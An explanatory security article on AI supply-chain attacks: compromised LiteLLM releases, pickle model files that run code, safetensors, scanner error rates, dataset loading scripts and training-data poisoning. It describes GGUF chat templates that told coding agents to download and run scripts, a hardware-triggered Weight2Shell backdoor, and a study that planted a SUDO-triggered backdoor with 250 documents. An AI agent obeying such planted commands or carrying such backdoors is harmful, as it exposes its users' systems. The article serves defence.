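To sign a file, the publisher computes a checksum of it and signs the checksum with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that someone with the private key signed the file and that it has not changed since. The check does not cover what the code does or whether the publisher intended to release it.

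Both limits mattered in October because LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malware. The new Docker image would presumably have passed a signature check. Signing helps against an attacker who tampers with a file after the build or uploads a replacement from elsewhere. The March packages did come from elsewhere, but LiteLLM only began signing its Docker images afterwards.

The company replaced its signing key on 23 October. Since 15 November it has used keyless signing, in which the pipeline obtains a short-lived certificate for each signature and stores no permanent key that could be stolen. A hijacked pipeline could still get a certificate and sign whatever it had built. To address the actual cause, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of, and began revoking every token for its internal systems and vendors' platforms.

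### Exposure in March and October

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Route to PyPI | Direct upload with stolen credentials | LiteLLM's release pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads | Over 119,000, by PyPI's count | About 49,000, by Wiz's count |
| Official Docker images | Clean | Malicious for 2 hours 34 minutes |

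The October figures average about 470 downloads a minute, compared with 780 in March. Both attacks started before dawn in California, so the time of day doesn't explain the gap. More users may have pinned their versions after March, or Wiz and PyPI may count downloads differently.

LiteLLM's official Docker image stayed clean in March because LiteLLM built it from a list of dependencies with exact versions and did not use the compromised PyPI packages. In October, the hijacked pipeline produced the image. Setting exact versions protects a project from changes in its dependencies, but the October change was in LiteLLM itself.

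Users of the images were most exposed if they pulled a moving tag, a label such as `latest` that the publisher shifts to each new release. On 21 October, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` all pointed to the malicious image. The protection LiteLLM had added for numbered tags could not protect these, because they are supposed to move. The images stayed up almost an hour longer than the PyPI package because staff first had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. Enterprise customers who used the company's private registry were not affected.

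### Testing the defences

| Defence | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions with hashes | Protects anyone who did not update that morning | The same, if image users also fixed their version |
| Three-day wait before new releases | Blocks both versions | Blocks the PyPI package, but not the Docker image |
| Trusted publishing | Leaves no permanent PyPI token to steal | Already in use, and did not stop the attack |
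| Provenance records | Reveal an upload from outside the pipeline, if someone checks | Help only if they name the true source of the code |
| Isolated build steps | Probably keep the token away from Trivy | Already in use, and did not stop the attack |
| Fewer secrets per process | Limits what the malware can steal | Would probably have stopped the attack at the agent tool |

A lock file was the most reliable protection available to users. In both attacks, pinning the version number alone would have been enough, because the attackers published new versions and left the old ones untouched. Hashes matter when someone substitutes a different file under the same name and version. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so its output is not a proper lock file. Lock files are also vulnerable when somebody regenerates them, and a team that did this at noon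 UTC on 24 March could have locked in the malicious version and its hash.

The container equivalent of a hash is the image digest, a checksum that identifies one exact image. An operator who starts containers by digest gets the same image every time, even if the tags later point to a different one.

A waiting period protects a team when it does update. The installer ignores any release younger than a set age, and PyPI suggests three days as an example. The malicious versions lasted less than three hours each time, so even a one-day wait would have kept them out. However, the settings PyPI describes apply to pip and uv, not to Docker, which would have kept fetching `latest`. A fair objection to waiting is that somebody has to install new releases first. McMahon found the March malware by installing it. If everyone waited three days, discovery would depend more on the researchers who scan new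 releases for PyPI, and attackers might write malware that stays inactive for a week.

Trusted publishing would have denied the March attackers the token they used. But they also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account that day, so they might have found another way to publish. PyPI recommends combining trusted publishing with a human review of each release. LiteLLM had such a review in October, but attackers passed it with two stolen tokens.

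A provenance record can identify the repository and workflow that produced a file. The March uploads could not have carried a genuine record from LiteLLM's pipeline, so a tool that required one would have rejected them. Provenance records might not have exposed the October compromise, because the genuine release repository published the package after the attacker had redirected it to other code. A record that named only the release repository would have looked normal. If it had also named the repository that supplied the code, a user who knew the right address could have spotted the change. LiteLLM planned to add provenance records after March, according to its description of the new pipeline.

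Isolation and smaller sets of secrets both limit what a thief can get from any one place. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* set out a plan to split the company's release pipeline into four isolated parts for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. That plan addresses the build job with 230 secrets, but not the agent tool, which was outside the pipeline and held a more powerful credential than anything in that job. If the tool had held a token that could only propose code changes, the attacker would have had to get each change past a reviewer, though revoking one key in May would have been simpler.

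Users can apply this to their own gateways, up to a point. A gateway needs its provider keys, but it doesn't need a developer's SSH keys or browser passwords, and running it in its own container keeps those out of reach. Provider keys with low spending limits are worth less to a thief. A gateway also contacts a short, predictable list of providers, so an operator can block all its other outgoing connections, which is much harder to do on a developer's laptop. In both attacks, such a block would have stopped the malware from sending stolen data to a lookalike domain.

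### Waiting or patching quickly

A waiting period also delays security fixes. LiteLLM had several serious programming flaws in 2026, and users needed the fixes quickly. Once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new code to work out the flaw, and LiteLLM argues that AI agents now let them do this immediately. A user who waits three days to update is exposed during that time to anyone who has worked out the flaw.

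The usual middle ground is to delay installing routine releases but install security fixes at once. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two popular automatic dependency updaters, already do this by default. It seems the right policy for most teams, since routine releases are seldom urgent. Its weakness is that it relies on somebody to label a release as a security fix. An attacker with as much access as the one in October might be able to write a convincing security notice for a malicious version, and the most diligent users would then install it first.

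Since the October attack, LiteLLM has tried another approach for its most severe flaws: a private registry where organisations can get a fix before the company publishes the code and the advisory. These organisations gain time, but everyone else stays vulnerable a little longer to anyone who already knows about the flaw. Private fixes also get less scrutiny from outsiders, who raised the alarm in March.

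### Attacks on related packages

LiteLLM avoided one attack because it did not depend on the compromised package. On 11 May 2026 researchers at Aikido Security discovered a campaign that had put malware into more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the official Python client of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM does not use that client and instead sends requests to every provider with httpx, a general-purpose web library, so the company behind LiteLLM did not have to check its versions or replace any keys. A user who had installed mistralai 2.4.6 for other code was still at risk, although the malware ran only when a program imported the package.

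The same reasoning applies to LiteLLM's own users. An application that sent its requests directly to a single provider would have been safe from both LiteLLM attacks, even without a lock file or a waiting period.

TeamPCP's next target on PyPI was telnyx, a telephone-services package, on 27 March. PyPI had a faster process for this case, in which reports from trusted researchers trigger an automatic quarantine. The malicious versions still stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM's. The first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes, and the quarantine followed almost two hours later.

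The torchtriton attack of December 2022 relied on dependency confusion and required no stolen credentials. Trusted publishing would not have stopped it, because the attacker legitimately owned the name on PyPI. A lock file with hashes would have rejected the malicious package. A three-day wait would have worked only at first. People who installed PyTorch's nightly build for Linux from 25 to 30 December could get the malicious package, and by the 29th it would have been old enough to pass.

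## Model files that run code when loaded

Lock files and waiting periods protect Python packages but not model files. A vLLM server that fetches a model by name normally downloads whatever files the hub currently holds under that name.

A model is also harder to inspect than a package. On 26 November 2026, Hugging Face had 226,310 public repositories for GGUF, a format popular for running language models on ordinary computers. They held 2.56 petabytes of weights, or about 11 GB each, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Almost all of that is numbers, which a defender cannot check by reading. Many models also come from strangers. Anyone with an account can upload one, and the hub had 3,273,389 public model repositories that day. In some formats, the model file is also a program that runs when somebody loads it.

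### How pickle rebuilds an object

Pickle is the main model file format that can run code when loaded. A pickle file is a list of instructions for building an object. A small interpreter in Python carries them out in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, adding and removing items at the top.

The instructions can call functions because Python objects vary so much. To restore a calendar date, for example, Python imports the `date` class and calls it with the saved value. A programmer can also choose how Python should rebuild a class of objects by writing a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments to the file, and Python calls that function when somebody loads it. The function doesn't have to build anything, as this harmless program shows:

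```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("Hello from the file",))

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())   # save
pickle.loads(data)                # load: prints "Hello from the file"
```

The saved data contains these instructions, apart from some bookkeeping:

| Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two text instructions | Adds the names `builtins` and `print` | Two names |
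| `STACK_GLOBAL` | Removes the names and imports the function they identify | The function `print` |
| A text instruction and `TUPLE1` | Adds the greeting, packed as a list of arguments | The function and its arguments |
| `REDUCE` | Removes both, calls the function and adds its result | `None`, because `print` returns nothing |
| `STOP` | Returns the top item as the loaded object | Empty |

The class `Greeting` does not appear in the data, so the trick works on a computer that doesn't have the class. An attacker would name a function that runs operating-system commands instead of `print`. Python's documentation warns that the format is not secure and advises loading only trusted data. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

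A PyTorch model file, which usually ends in `.pt` or `.pth`, is a ZIP archive. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the archive stores the weights as files of raw numbers in one folder, and a separate pickle file, `data.pkl`, describes how to assemble them. An attacker only needs to change `data.pkl`. The model can work normally afterwards, so the victim may notice nothing.

### Safetensors

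To restore a tensor, a grid of numbers such as a layer's weights, a program needs only its name, number type, shape and position in the file. Hugging Face's safetensors format, released in September 2022, stores this information and the numbers but no code. Each file contains eight bytes that give the length of a header, then the header itself in the text format JSON, then the raw numbers.

Suppose a tiny model has a tensor `w` with the values 1.0 and 2.0, and a tensor `b` with the value 0.5. Its header could be this single line of 108 characters:

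```json
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]},"b":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1],"data_offsets":[8,12]}}
```

`F32` means that each number takes up four bytes. The whole file is 128 bytes long:

| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `6C 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | 108, the header's length, with the lowest byte first |
| 8–115 | The JSON line above | Names, types, shapes and positions |
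| 116–123 | `00 00 80 3F 00 00 00 40` | 1.0 and 2.0, the values of `w` |
| 124–127 | `00 00 00 3F` | 0.5, the value of `b` |

The loader reads the length, then the header, and counts the offsets from byte 116, where the numbers begin. It can check the header's consistency with simple arithmetic. `w` has two four-byte numbers, which matches its offsets of 0 and 8. The same check works on a GPT-2 entry in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation*, which has 768 four-byte numbers and offsets 3,072 bytes apart. The library's source code on docs.rs includes errors for inconsistent entries and for headers over about 100 MB, which could otherwise exhaust the computer's memory.

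The safetensors format cannot store a function call. If an attacker names a tensor `print`, the loader treats the name as a label and returns the tensor.

### What safetensors does not prevent

The program that reads the file can still have bugs. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, commissioned Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library. *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) warned that two parsers might interpret the same header differently because JSON's rules leave some cases open, such as what to do when a name occurs twice. A scanner could then check one tensor while the server loads another. The report also discussed polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once.

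Code that comes with the weights is a larger gap. A safetensors file does not describe how the layers work, so the program that loads it needs code for the model's architecture. If the architecture is new, its makers often include this code as Python files in the same repository as the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files with all the user's permissions if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, no matter how safe the format of the weights is.

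Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, searched 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories for custom code that runs when a model is loaded and found it in 36,697, or 1.74%. They counted repositories that had a custom-code tag or Python files with names that Transformers or PyTorch Hub recognises. These repositories include some well-known models, such as DeepSeek-R1. On PyTorch Hub, all 26 repositories relied on custom code.

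The researchers also ran Bandit, a tool that looks for insecure patterns in Python code, on the files that could run during loading. It reported at least one problem in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. This figure overstates the danger, because 78% of the reports were about `assert` statements, which are rarely a security problem. The 4,415 reports of downloads without an integrity check are more worrying, because a user might read a repository's code, decide to trust it, and later run something different that it downloaded. Four scanners that mainly inspect model files, including PickleScan and ModelScan, reported nothing in the code that runs during loading.

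Refusing custom code works only if the library enforces the refusal. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three known vulnerabilities in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. The vulnerabilities let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard against custom code. In June 2026, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported another flaw that let malicious models run code.

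Configuration values can be dangerous too. A model's configuration file may specify which class the library builds or which other repository it uses. If the library acts on such a value without checking it, whoever wrote the file can choose what code runs. GGUF files also contain a chat template, a short script that the runtime applies to every prompt to arrange the conversation into the text the model receives.

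In November 2026, attackers used chat templates to try to get people and coding agents to run malicious commands. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security project malspark scanned Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two had a Windows remote-access trojan attached after the weights, where the runtime never reads. Their template made the model begin each reply with a command that would unpack and start the trojan. The attackers used the templates of the other three to tell coding agents to download and run a script. Loading the files did no harm by itself, because a person or an agent still had to run the command. Agents with shell access may do that without asking.

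The weights alone can carry an attack. *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a backdoor called Weight2Shell, which the security company CertiK demonstrated. It uses slight differences in how processors round numbers to make an agent call tools only on certain hardware. A buyer who tests the model on one type of GPU and runs it on another could miss the backdoor. Storing the weights in safetensors would not remove it, nor would it remove bad behaviour that a model learned from poisoned training data.

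### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch's developers kept pickle and limited what it can do. With `weights_only=True`, `torch.load` uses a modified pickle interpreter that imports nothing and calls only functions and classes on a short list, mostly those that rebuild tensors. If a PyTorch file contained the instructions from the `Greeting` example, loading would stop with an error that names `print`.

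PyTorch 1.13 introduced the setting in late 2022 but left it off by default. In version 2.4 the developers began warning that the default would change. They made the change in test builds in November 2024 and released it in version 2.6 in January 2025. Checkpoints, the saved states of a model in training, can be as dangerous when they come from a colleague as when they come from a stranger. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cited an incident in which an intern at ByteDance planted code in checkpoints to attack training runs on a large cluster.

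In April 2025, a flaw in the restriction became public. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records that in versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious model could run code even with `weights_only=True`. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3. Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces the advisory, in which Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, points out that PyTorch's official documentation had treated the setting as safe. The fix appears to have stopped `torch.load` from passing some files to a separate loader that the restriction did not cover, which handles another PyTorch format called TorchScript.

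Version 2.6.0 already contained the fix, so anyone who had upgraded to get the new default was safe from the flaw before the record appeared. The flaw mattered most to people who had stayed on an older version and turned the setting on themselves, because the official advice they followed had given them reason to think they were protected.

A second flaw followed in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the restricted interpreter did not properly check some instructions and some details of the stored numbers. A crafted file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. A list of permitted functions does not prevent this, because the attack does not need a forbidden function. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 8.8.

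The restriction is still the default in PyTorch 2.13, unless a program supplies its own pickle module. PyTorch now describes it more modestly, saying that it narrows the attack surface but does not stop denial-of-service attacks and may not prevent all memory corruption. vLLM 0.21.0 requires PyTorch 2.11.0, which has both fixes. People who install PyTorch from a Linux distribution's packages may still be exposed. In mid-2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* listed the distribution's PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 packages as still vulnerable to the memory flaw.

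Other libraries can also override the default. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a text-processing library, turns the restriction off because its models won't load otherwise. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that PyTorch Lightning, a popular training library, does not enforce it. An operator can force the restriction on every call to `torch.load` by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, but models like flair's will then fail to load.

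Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that is not on the list allowed by PyTorch's restricted mode. They then tried to load 252 harmless models made with 16 libraries. The restricted mode loaded every model from 12 libraries and none from the other four, which were flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. A team that uses one of those four has to extend the list, turn off the restriction or find another format.

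Their own tool, PickleBall, makes a separate list for each library of the classes and functions a harmless model needs. It builds the list by analysing the library's source code, which takes a median of 14 seconds, and blocks everything else during loading. It stopped all 84 malicious models in the test and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's mode. Most of its failures were YOLO models, partly because these refer to the same code by inconsistent names. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful, although they knew of no such attack.

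### How many models still use pickle

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories of any age that had at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained a pickle file, judging by file extensions.

In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same popularity threshold but counted only repositories created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026. Of 10,023 such repositories, 929 (9.3%) had pickle files. They also checked files that Hugging Face had not scanned and found that 580 did not need pickle, despite their extensions.

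The fall from 44.9% to 9.3% suggests that most people who publish popular new models have moved to other formats. It does not mean that most of the old pickle files disappeared, because the later study left out every model from before July 2025, and many of those are probably still in use.

Download counts can overstate how often people load pickle models. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise in monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. But Hugging Face counts downloads by repository, and most of the 2.1 billion were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many of those users probably loaded the safetensors version. Repositories with only pickle files had a little over 400 million downloads a month, which is a better minimum estimate.

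### What scanners find

A pickle scanner lists the functions a file would import, without running the file, and checks them against lists of dangerous or permitted names. Hugging Face runs such scanners and shows the results on its pages.

The hub labelled 8,859 of the pickle files in the study by Qin and colleagues: 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers inspected all 21 unsafe files by hand and found them all harmless. Most were YOLO models that use `getattr`, a standard function for looking up part of an object. Attackers also use `getattr`, so a scanner that checks only names can't tell harmless uses from malicious ones. The researchers did not inspect the other 8,838 files in the same way, so the study does not rule out malicious files among them.

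Confirmed attacks are rare. The malspark scan covered every public model repository on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all in GGUF format, or about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories. An earlier project, MalHug, found 91 malicious models, according to Siddiq and colleagues. Both figures include only what the scanners could recognise, so neither is a full count. Researchers can also mislabel harmless models as malicious. When Qin and colleagues reused the malicious models from the PickleBall study, they ran one in an isolated environment, found it harmless and removed it.

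Two studies from 2026 measured how often scanners are wrong. Qin and colleagues tested scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, most of them real. *Beyond F1*, by Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay, used synthetic files in 65 harmless and 70 malicious groups. The error rates below cover only the cases in which the scanner reached a verdict.

| Scanner | Study | Reached a verdict | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed |
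|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| ModelScan | Lan and colleagues | 49.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| Fickling | Lan and colleagues | 81.5% | 100% | 0% |
| ModelAudit | Lan and colleagues | 100% | 92.3% | 0% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

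Every verdict ModelScan returned in the eBay study was correct, but it returned none for 48 of the 70 malicious groups, so its perfect score is misleading. A pipeline that treats "no alert" as "safe" would have let all 48 through. Fickling and ModelAudit had high false-alarm rates, but the harmless files in the study often contained constructions that could have been dangerous, and a cautious reviewer might want to know about them.

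DITTO is Qin and colleagues' own scanner. It simulates the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, records how the file uses each suspicious function, and asks a language model whether that use fits normal model loading. This lets it accept YOLO's `getattr`. It takes about 4.2 seconds per model, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the other scanners. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. The team also built the benchmark, so DITTO may do less well on attacks they did not think of.

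Because malicious models are rare, even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one file in 45,000 is malicious and the scanner always catches it. With DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7%, a scan of 45,000 files would produce one correct alert and about 315 false ones. With PickleScan's rate of 28.7%, it would produce about 12,900 false ones. People who see that many false alarms are likely to start ignoring alerts.

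Attackers can also deliberately evade scanners. Researchers have repeatedly built malicious files that the machine-learning library loaded but scanners passed as clean or could not open. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe if a determined attacker could have made it.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Danger it removes | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Code in the weights file | Custom code, unsafe settings and weights trained to misbehave |
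| Restricted loader | Calls to functions outside its list | Flaws in the loader, and libraries that turn it off |
| Scanner | Attacks it recognises | New attacks and files it cannot open |
| Isolated conversion | Pickle code running on the production server | Harmful behaviour in the weights |
| Pinned revision | Later changes to the repository | Anything harmful in the chosen version |
| Model signature | Changes to the files after signing | A dishonest publisher or a hijacked signing process |

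Safetensors should be the first choice wherever a model is available in that format, because it removes the pickle problem without anyone having to decide whether the file is safe. A restricted loader is the next best option because it blocks unfamiliar functions by default, while many scanners look only for functions already listed as dangerous. Scanning is still useful for a hub, which handles millions of files and can remove the worst ones for everybody.

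If a model exists only as a pickle file, a team can convert it to safetensors. The converter has to load the pickle file first, so malicious code in the file can run during the conversion. Trail of Bits found this problem in the conversion tool that came with safetensors. The conversion should run in a temporary container with no network access and no keys, and the team should keep only the safetensors file. Malicious code could still change the model's weights during the conversion, so converting the file doesn't make the weights more trustworthy. Some models, such as YOLO, also store their structure in the pickle file, so they would need matching code from their library to run after conversion.

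Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository with a version history, and an operator can pin a model to one exact version, as a lock file does for software packages. Pinning would have helped some victims of the malspark case. The attacker uploaded the two models with the trojan on 22 and 24 November but didn't add the template that triggered it until the 26th. A server pinned to a version from before the 26th would still have had the trojan on its disk, but nothing in the model's replies would have started it. If a model's custom code comes from another repository, that code needs its own pin.

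Pinning also doesn't affect copies on other sites. According to Faisal, Hugging Face had disabled the malicious models by 28 November, but a copy was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models.

Model signing extends package signing to all of a model's files, including the configuration, custom code and chat template. A signature that covers only the weights would miss the files used in most of the attacks in this section. The loader should check the signature before it opens any file, since a pickle file could run code before a later check. *CryptoTensors* (2025) takes a related approach, extending the safetensors format itself to protect models during distribution.

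A signature would help against someone who tampers with a company's mirror of a well-known model, but it would not have protected the people who downloaded the five malicious GGUF models, because the attackers published those under their own accounts and could have signed them. The models were advertised as "uncensored", and they appealed to users because the original makers would not have released them. A user of such a model could replace its chat template with the original maker's and keep the model away from any agent that can run commands, but would still have no good way to check the weights.

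## Datasets as a way into the stack

An attacker can use a dataset to run code when somebody loads it, to exploit a flaw in the program that reads its files, or to change what a model learns. Developers have largely dealt with the first two through safer formats and updates. The third is much harder to prevent, because a harmful training document can be ordinary text in a valid file.

### Loading scripts

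Hugging Face's datasets library lets a Python program fetch a dataset by name with the function `load_dataset`. It can read common formats such as CSV and Parquet by itself. For unsupported formats or complicated preparation, the dataset's maker could add a Python loading script, as Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script* explains. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation*, older versions of the library downloaded and imported any such script. Loading such a dataset therefore ran a stranger's code with the user's permissions.

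Hugging Face scanned uploads for malware, but its page *Load a dataset from the Hub* still advised users to review the scripts and their authors. In a forum thread, *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, the company said it had turned off its website's dataset viewer for datasets with scripts because some people were abusing it.

Hugging Face withdrew support for dataset scripts in stages. Version 2.16.0 of its `datasets` library, released in December 2023, added a warning and the `trust_remote_code` setting, according to the release notes (*huggingface/datasets 2.16.0*). Later versions refused to run a script unless the user turned that setting on. Version 4.0.0, released in July 2025, removed script support. Around 21 July, a user following an official tutorial reported the resulting error on Hugging Face's issue list.

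The removal broke some well-known datasets. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported that GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, no longer loaded, and a maintainer replied that they had no time to convert it. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user with the same problem was advised to load a copy without a script from a different account or go back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. Loading the copy means trusting whoever made it. Going back to an earlier version makes it possible to run scripts again, and so does a lock file that still lists one of those versions.

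As with a pickle model, it is safer to convert the dataset once in an isolated container, in this case to Parquet. However, many loading scripts need network access to download their data.

### Flaws in the programs that read data files

A Parquet file contains a table, stored column by column, and metadata that describes the columns. It can be loaded without a script of its own, but the program that reads it can have flaws.

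PyArrow, the Python library that the datasets library uses to read Parquet, had a critical vulnerability. Pitrou (2023), in *CVE-2023-47248*, announced that a malicious file could run code in any application that used PyArrow 0.14.0 to 14.0.0 to read Parquet, Feather or Arrow IPC data from an untrusted source. PyArrow let programmers define their own column types and stored some of these definitions as pickles inside the data file, so someone who avoided pickle models could still unknowingly load a pickle. OSV's *CVE-2023-47248* lists 14.0.1 as the fixed version and notes that the flaw did not affect Arrow libraries for other languages.

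*CVE-2025-30065* (Wu, 2025) disclosed a separate flaw in Apache Parquet's Java library on 1 April 2025. The flaw was in parquet-avro, a module that can read a description of the table from the file's metadata. It affected versions up to 1.15.0, and version 1.15.1 fixed it. An attacker had to get a vulnerable system to read a specially made file, so data pipelines and analytics systems that accepted files from outside were most at risk. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 10.0, the maximum.

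There seems to be no public report of an attack using either flaw. For the Java flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a proof of concept but no active exploitation on 2 May 2025, according to MITRE's *Apache Parquet Java* (2025). Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-47248 pyarrow* gives the PyArrow flaw an EPSS score of 0.877. EPSS estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, so a high score is a good reason to update the software but not evidence of an attack.

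Ordinary maintenance works well here. A scanner can detect the vulnerable version of either library, and an update removes the flaw. A server that never reads data files may not need the libraries at all. Teams also have to scan the machines that prepare the training data, because a scan of a Python model server would not find an old Java library on the data preparation cluster.

### Web data that changes after collection

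Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion addresses, each with a caption. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, and publishing copies can cause privacy and copyright problems. Anyone training on such a dataset has to download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainers collected the list. By then, a website may have a new owner who serves different images.

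Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, it expires and anyone can buy it. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. In LAION-400M, from 2021, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 6.48% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity photographs. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

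New datasets had the same problem. When COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some domains had expired in the meantime.

The attack only affects people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests, returning an error instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. This is probably an underestimate, since they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the domains they bought.

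They also tested the effect on a model by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total. The trained model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of cases. In a second test, they made an image filter flag a chosen image as unsafe in more than 90% of attempts.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of real attacks in two datasets and found none. The closest case was a domain whose new owner returned an advertisement in place of every image.

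Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because many training datasets use periodic snapshots of the site. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently, even if editors undo it on the site minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot, ignoring limits such as bans on the attacker's accounts. They suggested holding each snapshot back and applying any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. As with new Python packages, a short wait gives other people time to notice the problem. Of the vandalism that editors eventually catch, they undo about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day.

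### Checking a snapshot with hashes

When maintainers collect a dataset, they can publish a checksum for each item, such as a SHA-256 hash. A downloader recomputes the hashes and discards any item whose hash does not match.

Suppose a tiny text dataset has two records, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and "hello world". An attacker wrote the second one and posted it online before the maintainer collected the data. These are the first eight characters of the SHA-256 hashes:

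| What the user downloads | Published hash | Hash of the download | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fox sentence, unchanged | `d7a8fbb3` | `d7a8fbb3` | Accept |
| The fox sentence with a full stop added | `d7a8fbb3` | `ef537f25` | Reject |
| The attacker's "hello world", unchanged | `b94d27b9` | `b94d27b9` | Accept |

The hash check accepts the attacker's text because the maintainer computed the published hash from it, though the check would reject the same text with a harmless full stop added. As with packages and models, a match shows only that the data has not changed since the maintainer hashed it.

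A strict hash check can reject many images that have changed harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million images in the dataset Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, probably almost all of them harmless, since websites often resize or recompress their images. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

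An organisation can avoid further losses by keeping and hashing its own copy of the data, if it can afford the storage and is legally allowed to keep the copy. It should store the hashes where people who can edit the data can't change them.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded, but users have to turn the check on.

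### Documents that are harmful from the start

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a few bad documents could affect a language model despite the large amount of web text it learns from. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), they trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data.

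The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document had some normal text, then the trigger, then random gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker therefore needs about the same number of documents as training sets grow, while the number of places to plant them increases.

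The result has limits. Gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic argues that attackers mostly struggle to get documents into the training data at all, so knowing how many they need may not help them much.

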